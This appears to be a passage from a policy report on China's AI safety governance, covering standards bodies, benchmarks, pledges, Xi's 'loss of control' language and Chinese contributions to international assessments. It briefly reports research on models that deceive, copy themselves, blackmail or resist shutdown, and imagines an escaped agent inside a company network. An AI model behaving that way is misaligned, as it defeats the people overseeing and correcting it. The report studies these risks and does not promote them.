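Zhou Bowen, who proposed the 45-degree law, chairs WG9. According to AI Safety in China, Wei Kai is one of four vice-chairs. His think tank ranks loss of control fairly low. The other three vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a national centre that evaluates the security of information technology, all of which work mainly on cybersecurity or policing.

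At the first meeting on 31 March, Zhou called on the group to anticipate frontier risks and to explore how countries could recognise each other's test results. Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for the year:

1. Grading the security of AI applications
2. Measuring how mature an organisation's AI security is
3. Services in which AI imitates a person
4. AI agents
5. Guardrails
6. Data security and personal information

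Loss of control and weapons are not on this list, though work on agents and guardrails could help with both. Zhou's position evidently doesn't let him set the agenda alone. But the list covers only the most immediate work, and WG9 must also propose a wider system of AI safety standards. TC260's draft plan of January 2025 included standards on loss of control, so a revised plan that dropped them would be a bad sign for Zhou's side.

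The group has grown quickly. More than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations attended its meeting in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). A large membership makes companies more likely to follow the standards, but it also gives many of them a chance to weaken those standards.

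### Official tests and company pledges

CAICT's tests have moved closer to the concerns of the frontier-risk researchers. On 10 February 2026, it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, with a section on frontier safety that includes loss of control, deception, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT included this section even though it had given the subject a medium-low grade less than three months earlier.

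CAICT has been slower to run the new tests. *AI Safety in China* found that the categories announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark. The year's first results were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

In July, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another body under MIIT, started its own benchmark and invited companies and experts to help build it. The centre argued that existing frameworks did not meet the country's needs. According to Chen's report in the South China Morning Post, the benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine automated attacks on the models with human checks.

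None of the six dimensions is specifically about loss of control. "Value alignment" could include some of it, but the benchmark's 31 risks in five categories suggest otherwise. The centre probably took its list from the CAC standard, which also has 31 risks and puts political content first. If so, CAICT had not persuaded even a sister institute in its own ministry to test for frontier risks.

The company pledges are the clearest example of a safety idea entering China from abroad. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies from several countries promised to set risk thresholds and act when a model crossed them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. CAICT's industry alliance followed with the 17-company pledge seven months later. Singer and colleagues see this as evidence that safety ideas can spread without a treaty when they suit a country's own interests.

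In early February 2026, 13 companies signed another of the alliance's pledges, this one on agent safety. MIIT issued its first warning about the agent OpenClaw at about the same time. The alliance then began collecting good practices from cloud providers and testing their security. It could respond quickly partly because a pledge needs no legislation, but for the same reason a company that breaks one risks little more than embarrassment.

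### Loss of control, from expert warnings to Xi's speeches

The idea that people must not lose control of AI appears in expert, official and party texts published over several years. The dates show who first used it in public, but not whether one group persuaded another.

| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Science ministry advisory body chaired by Xue Lan | AI must always be under human control |
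| May 2024 | Yao, Xue and foreign scientists in the journal *Science* | Advanced AI could cause an irreversible loss of human control |
| September 2024 | TC260, framework 1.0 | Loss of control is a future ethical risk |
| January 2025 | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos | AI needs working brakes before anyone can accelerate with confidence |
| April 2025 | Xi at the Politburo session on AI | AI brings unprecedented risks and needs monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
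| September 2025 | TC260, framework 2.0 | Preventing loss of control is a principle |
| January 2026 | Xi at the Politburo session on future industries | Officials should prepare early for technology going out of control |
| July 2026 | Xi at WAIC | China must keep improving its measures against loss of control |
| September 2026 | TC260, framework 3.0 | Preventing loss of control remains one of five principles |

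The timing suggests that the experts had some influence. Xue's advisory body wanted AI to be "always under human control" five years before Xi (2026) used the same phrase in his speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*. Shanghai AI Lab also has a direct link to the 2025 principle through its researcher Wang Yingchun, who explained it on the CAC's website and called it a "major leap" in the thinking behind AI governance, China Daily reported. Xi's speech, ten months later, included his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

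Arcesati also noticed that Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks, and took this as a possible sign of concern about flaws in model design. But TC260 uses the same two terms for two of its three classes of risk, so Xi's speechwriters may simply have used the bureaucracy's standard vocabulary. That would show that standards writers can influence how leaders talk about AI, but not that Xi has a view on model design.

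In other cases, the leaders raised an idea first. Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in April 2025, five months before TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle, so the committee may have been following him. ChinaTalk thinks Xi's words echoed CnAISDA's founding initiative, which would mean the experts raised these ideas before he did. But the main overlap between the Chinese texts is "early warning", and monitoring, warning and response are ordinary terms in Chinese emergency planning. The government had also added AI safety to its national emergency plan that February, the month CnAISDA was launched. For version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 clearly borrowed from Xi.

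Events are another possible explanation. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, about three months before the April study session, which is roughly how long such a session takes to prepare. OpenClaw's popularity prompted official warnings from February 2026, and TC260 announced WG9 while those warnings were still being issued. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* links renewed hopes for talks between Washington and Beijing to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026.

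Official alarm over OpenClaw and Mythos may explain why Xi raised the subject in public in July, but it came too late to explain what he told the Politburo in January. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives a broader reason in the DigiChina forum. When Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem. As the models approached the frontier, the problem became more immediate, and China also needed to show foreign audiences that it shared their concerns.

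Events and experts probably both influenced policy. When an alarming new model appears, officials want an explanation, and scientists who have warned about such models for years can give them one.

"Control" can also mean different things in Chinese AI policy. Arcesati points out that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's theory journal the day before Xi's WAIC speech seemed to use it to include preserving human judgement and power. Concordia AI has sometimes relied on weak evidence of concern about loss of control. *AI Safety in China #20* cited the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" in a 2025 essay, but officials use this slogan for many technologies. Xi's reference to "loss of control" in July is much better evidence because it is more specific, though it is unclear whether he meant a model that resists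 its developers.

### Growing access, limited power

Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in the same publication as Triolo, came back from WAIC in 2026 with a very different impression. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found that AI companies treated safety as a compliance matter and that loss of control was largely not among their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. He expects proposals about loss of control to get little support in China, and thinks cooperation against criminals who misuse AI has a better chance.

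Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and thought foreigners should now take China's safety community seriously. He quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me".

Graylin's and Triolo's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin asked what regulators and companies care about in their daily work, while Triolo mostly observed who was speaking and what they could test. Private conversations are hard to check, but Graylin's account fits the July benchmark and WG9's first priorities, and Triolo's fits the new appointments and the change in Xi's language.

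Other evidence suggests that the researchers' influence is limited. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that much of the academic debate on AI governance had little effect on policy. In spring 2026, its *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that Chinese experts and industry were still mainly focused on practical matters such as chip restrictions, content compliance and copyright. TC260's 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

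Legal scholars have also become more concerned, but their drafts have not yet become law. In early 2026, the two groups behind competing draft AI laws both published articles highlighting extreme risks, including loss of control. Zhou Hui, who leads one of the groups, also proposed the "safety valve". The groups' membership has begun to overlap, which may help them agree on a text. In October, Concordia AI was still reporting on expert drafts.

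The security and industrial agencies can block or reshape most of what the frontier-risk researchers propose. They decide which tests count when a company wants to launch a product. The researchers also depend on these agencies for their platform. MIIT oversees two of CnAISDA's eight founding members, and the official who confirmed the government's backing for CnAISDA works for the planning agency, which Lee counts among those that favour speed.

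Standards are the researchers' best chance to strongly influence policy, because a Chinese standard can impose heavy duties on companies without a new law. The standard on testing chatbots before launch already does this. WG9 could propose a similar standard for agents, with a test of whether an agent stops when told to. If regulators then refused to approve products that failed, companies would have to act on a warning first made by a few scientists in order to do business in China.

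## How Chinese findings reach international assessors

Chinese findings reach foreign assessors mainly through a few people who help write international reports, and through dialogues between scientists, companies or governments. Foreigners can also download many Chinese models and test them without help from China. The information assessors receive depends on the route. A co-author can include a test result in an assessment, while a diplomat usually conveys only a government's position.

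### Chinese roles in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists China among the 32 countries and international organisations with nominees on its Expert Advisory Panel. The United States isn't on the list. Panel members comment on a full draft, but the writers have the final say, so China's nominee can point out a mistake or a missing study but can't block a passage about China.

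The writers evidently have more influence than the panel members, and only one of them works for a Chinese institution: Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who is in the writing group of 24. None of the lead writers, chapter leads or core writers comes from a Chinese institution. Researchers at American universities and think tanks make up much of the writing group, although the list of panel nominees doesn't mention the US government.

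Two of the 24 senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua University. They review the same draft as the panel.

Eighteen companies and other industry bodies also reviewed the draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two South Korean firms, LG and Naver, but none of them is Chinese. This is probably the most important gap, because the report has a chapter on open-weight models and Chinese companies make many of the best ones. Alibaba or DeepSeek might have told the writers about tests they had run but never published.

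Some foreign contributors know Chinese work well. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who has studied how Chinese experts came to worry about frontier risks, is in the writing group. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led the World Internet Conference's report on catastrophic risk with Zeng Yi, was an informal reviewer.

### Whose work the report cites

The references better show whose evidence the writers used. The count below covers entries 47 to 933 in the reference list, 887 in total, which include the sources for the chapters on risks. In the rows about authors, an entry counts only if it names the organisation itself as an author, so work that employees published under their own names doesn't count.

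| What the entry contains | Entries | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese organisation as author | 2 | DeepSeek's papers on its V3 and R1 models |
| CAICT, TC260, Shanghai AI Lab or Concordia AI as author | 0 | |
| OpenAI as author | 16 | Model reports, misuse reports, safety policies and product news |
| Anthropic as author | 14 | Much the same mix |
| "DeepSeek" in the title | 5 | The two papers above, a journal version of one, and two outside studies |
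| "China" or "Chinese" in the title | 4 | Three on jobs and one on data centres |

The reference numbers seem to follow the order of the text, so the entries around a paper give a rough idea of why it is cited. DeepSeek's V3 paper appears among sources on distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output. The R1 paper appears among sources on what current models can do. Both probably serve as evidence of how AI works and how capable it is, and have little to do with its dangers.

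The strict rule misses a good deal of Chinese work. Researchers at Peking University led a long survey of alignment research, and K. Y. Ng and W. Gao, apparently Ng of Concordia AI and Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Lab, helped write it. The survey appears among the sources on how models learn the wrong goals. Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan helped write the 2024 article in *Science* on extreme risks, which appears next to a survey of why experts disagree about existential risk. Xue and Zhang also helped write the first Singapore Consensus, which appears near the start of the sources on loss of control.

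Chinese authors have contributed to the scientific background on loss of control, mostly through surveys and joint statements with Western scientists. Chinese test results are harder to find in the report. In July 2025, months before the report's evidence cutoff, Shanghai AI Lab published tests of whether models can deceive people and copy themselves. The lab's technical report is not among the 887 references, although two of them concern RepliBench, a British test of self-replication.

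The report may still draw on the four Chinese bodies, despite the zero in the table. TC260's framework and the lab's red and yellow lines would fit best in the later chapters on managing risk, and most of the sources for those chapters are numbered above 933.

The gap between DeepSeek and the American companies doesn't prove bias either. Some of OpenAI's 16 entries are data-centre announcements with no safety content. More importantly, American companies publish detailed reports on their models' dangers and on how criminals misuse them. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of Chinese releases, which leaves few Chinese results to cite.

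Open weights partly make up for this. The American evaluator METR ran its own tests on DeepSeek-V3, and its report appears among the sources on cyberattacks. Other researchers studied how R1 reasons. Assessors can learn a lot about a Chinese model this way without hearing from anyone in China, but they will learn much less about what Chinese testers have found or why they consider one risk more urgent than another.

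### More Chinese contributors in Singapore

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting of scientists on 18 and 19 May, and people from Chinese institutions had much larger roles in it.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | 2026 Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Senior roles | 2 of 24 senior advisers | 5 of 14 steering committee members |
| Writing team | 1 of 33 writers, not a lead writer | 2 of 7 writing coordinators, one of them a lead writer |
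| Chinese companies | None of 18 industry reviewers | Staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI among the contributors |

The five committee members are Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Both writing coordinators, Oskar Galeev and Ng, work for Concordia AI, which also supplied two of the seven people in the secretariat. The general list of contributors includes another 14 people from Chinese institutions, four of them from Shanghai AI Lab and two from CAICT.

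Singapore also put Chinese testers in contact with foreign government testers. The contributors include staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes and the European Union's AI Office, so someone from CAICT could explain its tests of coding models to people who do similar work. Nobody on the list comes from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI, and the list includes India's IT ministry but no Chinese ministry. TC260 isn't listed by name, but Zhou chairs its working group on AI safety.

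In a companion report, Bengio and colleagues set out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving them as few permissions as possible and making sure people can interrupt them. For each principle, they describe the governance context in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. The report can therefore include Chinese regulation even when no Chinese test is good enough to cite.

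The larger Chinese role doesn't necessarily mean that more Chinese evidence reaches international assessors. The Consensus is a research agenda, so the contributors mostly had to agree on which questions need answers. It is easier for someone from CAICT to agree that agents need better tests than to share test results for a named Chinese company's agent.

### Dialogues between scientists and with companies

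The International Dialogues on AI Safety, the series behind the 2025 Shanghai Consensus, mainly produce joint judgements. Assessors can learn from these that senior Chinese scientists take loss of control seriously, but the judgements add no new measurements. The meetings also bring ideas into China, such as Shanghai AI Lab's five red lines.

Concordia AI also talks to American companies directly. In October 2026, it briefed OpenAI staff on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell, citing Politico, writes that the group also met technology companies in New York and Washington, attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley, and took part in events around the United Nations General Assembly. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted.

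OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reviewed the International AI Safety Report, so what their staff learn from Concordia AI could influence their comments on a future edition. This route is indirect, and nobody has shown that a finding has reached the report this way. The visit dealt with politics as well as research. Tse and Ng said the discussions covered a possible international effort to slow the development of more powerful systems.

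### The channel between governments

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, so it was at most the first under Trump. Trump and Xi had also discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026, but they signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

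The September summit produced an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. It could carry evidence that no scientific paper contains, such as what an escaped agent did inside a company's network. But the two governments will probably keep most of this evidence to themselves. International assessors would then learn about an incident only if one side made it public.

The United States and China don't trust each other much. According to the full headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), each sees the other as the problem. An OpenAI executive was more hopeful, and Capelouto's *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China* (2026) describes communication between the two countries as a "starting place". This modest claim is fair, because officials who never talk will find it hard to start during an emergency.

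### Foreign findings travel to China more easily

Chinese readers follow foreign assessments closely. The International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, and by 24 February Liu and Yuan of Fudan University had published their essay on it. Their English introduction is only two short paragraphs and links to the full article on WeChat.

More than 100 experts contributed to the report in some way, but a team of just over 30 wrote it, and the countries involved nominated reviewers. The introduction describes the report as the work of all these experts and says they came from over 30 countries and international organisations, so a Chinese reader could easily think that China's nominee had helped to write it.

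Chinese reports also regularly cite Western test results. CAICT and the Fudan scholars, for example, both cite American tests of whether models resort to blackmail or resist shutdown. The count of references suggests that Western reports cite Chinese results much less often. Chinese researchers generally read English, and the American groups that ran these tests named the models when they published the results.

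### What gets lost on the way

Language is the simplest barrier. All 887 titles in the sample are in English. A foreign assessor wanting to cite CAICT's November 2025 results on coding models would have had to read 58 pages of Chinese or rely on a newsletter's summary. Machine translation has made this much easier, but the assessor still has to know the document exists.

Timing and scope also affect whether Chinese findings reach international assessors. CAICT's report came out on 24 November 2025, when the International AI Safety Report was nearly finished. The international report focuses on frontier risks, so much of what TC260 and CAICT write about, including data leaks and illegal content, has no obvious place in it. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI considers broader concerns such as privacy, so it may be a better audience for Chinese work on data protection and on unequal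 access to AI.

Most of CAICT's results don't name the model tested, so even with a good translation, foreign researchers couldn't repeat the tests or check whether a developer has fixed a problem. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro is much easier to use because it is in English and names the model.

Political distrust prevents some conversations. In July 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reported that Chinese technology companies had refused to meet a visiting delegation of congressional advisers. The delegation arrived while the United States was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. A company under such suspicion has good reason to fear that Americans will use its admissions about safety against it.

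American policy gives Chinese companies more reasons to be careful about sharing safety results. Maxwell reports that the Trump administration is considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and that two Republican lawmakers are investigating such use. Yet Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi, so Americans need reliable safety results on these models.

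### Do assessors hear the right people?

The Chinese contributors to these assessments are a small group who know each other well. Ng, Yao and Zhang contributed to both documents. Yao, Xue and Zhou are also leading figures in CnAISDA. Most of the group had warned publicly about severe risks before they took part. The group includes almost none of the regulators who decide what Chinese companies must test.

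The Western contributors are similarly unrepresentative. The Singapore list includes the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI, all of which campaign or do research on catastrophic risk. Their contributors' agreement with Yao and Tse about loss of control shows that concern exists in both countries, but it is much weaker evidence that the two governments, or most AI companies, agree.

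How much this matters depends on what the assessor wants to know. The tester's politics matter little if the question is whether a model can copy itself to another server, because others can repeat the test. The International AI Safety Report mostly covers questions of this kind. But an unrepresentative group can still leave out useful research. For example, foreigners may never see a good Chinese study of data poisoning if the people who could bring it to them are more interested in self-replication.

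The danger is greater when foreigners want to know what China will do. The American researchers asked Ng whether China would slow down if the United States did, but she doesn't work for the Chinese government. Concordia AI can describe the debate in Beijing better than almost anyone who writes in English, but it can't make promises for the government. Its American listeners could be too hopeful if they forget that regulators and companies in China may care more about content and compliance.

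These intermediaries are a skewed group of contributors, but dropping them would make the problem much worse. Without Ng, the writing group would have had nobody from a Chinese institution. Concordia AI has also reported awkward facts, such as CAICT's low ranking of loss of control.

It would be better to add people with different priorities. The next International AI Safety Report could invite Alibaba or Huawei to review the draft alongside OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since staff of both Chinese companies have already contributed in Singapore. It could also ask someone from CAICT to comment on the cyber chapter, since the institute has its own test results in that area. CAICT could publish a short English summary of each round of tests that names the models. This would take little effort, though the companies that did badly would probably object.
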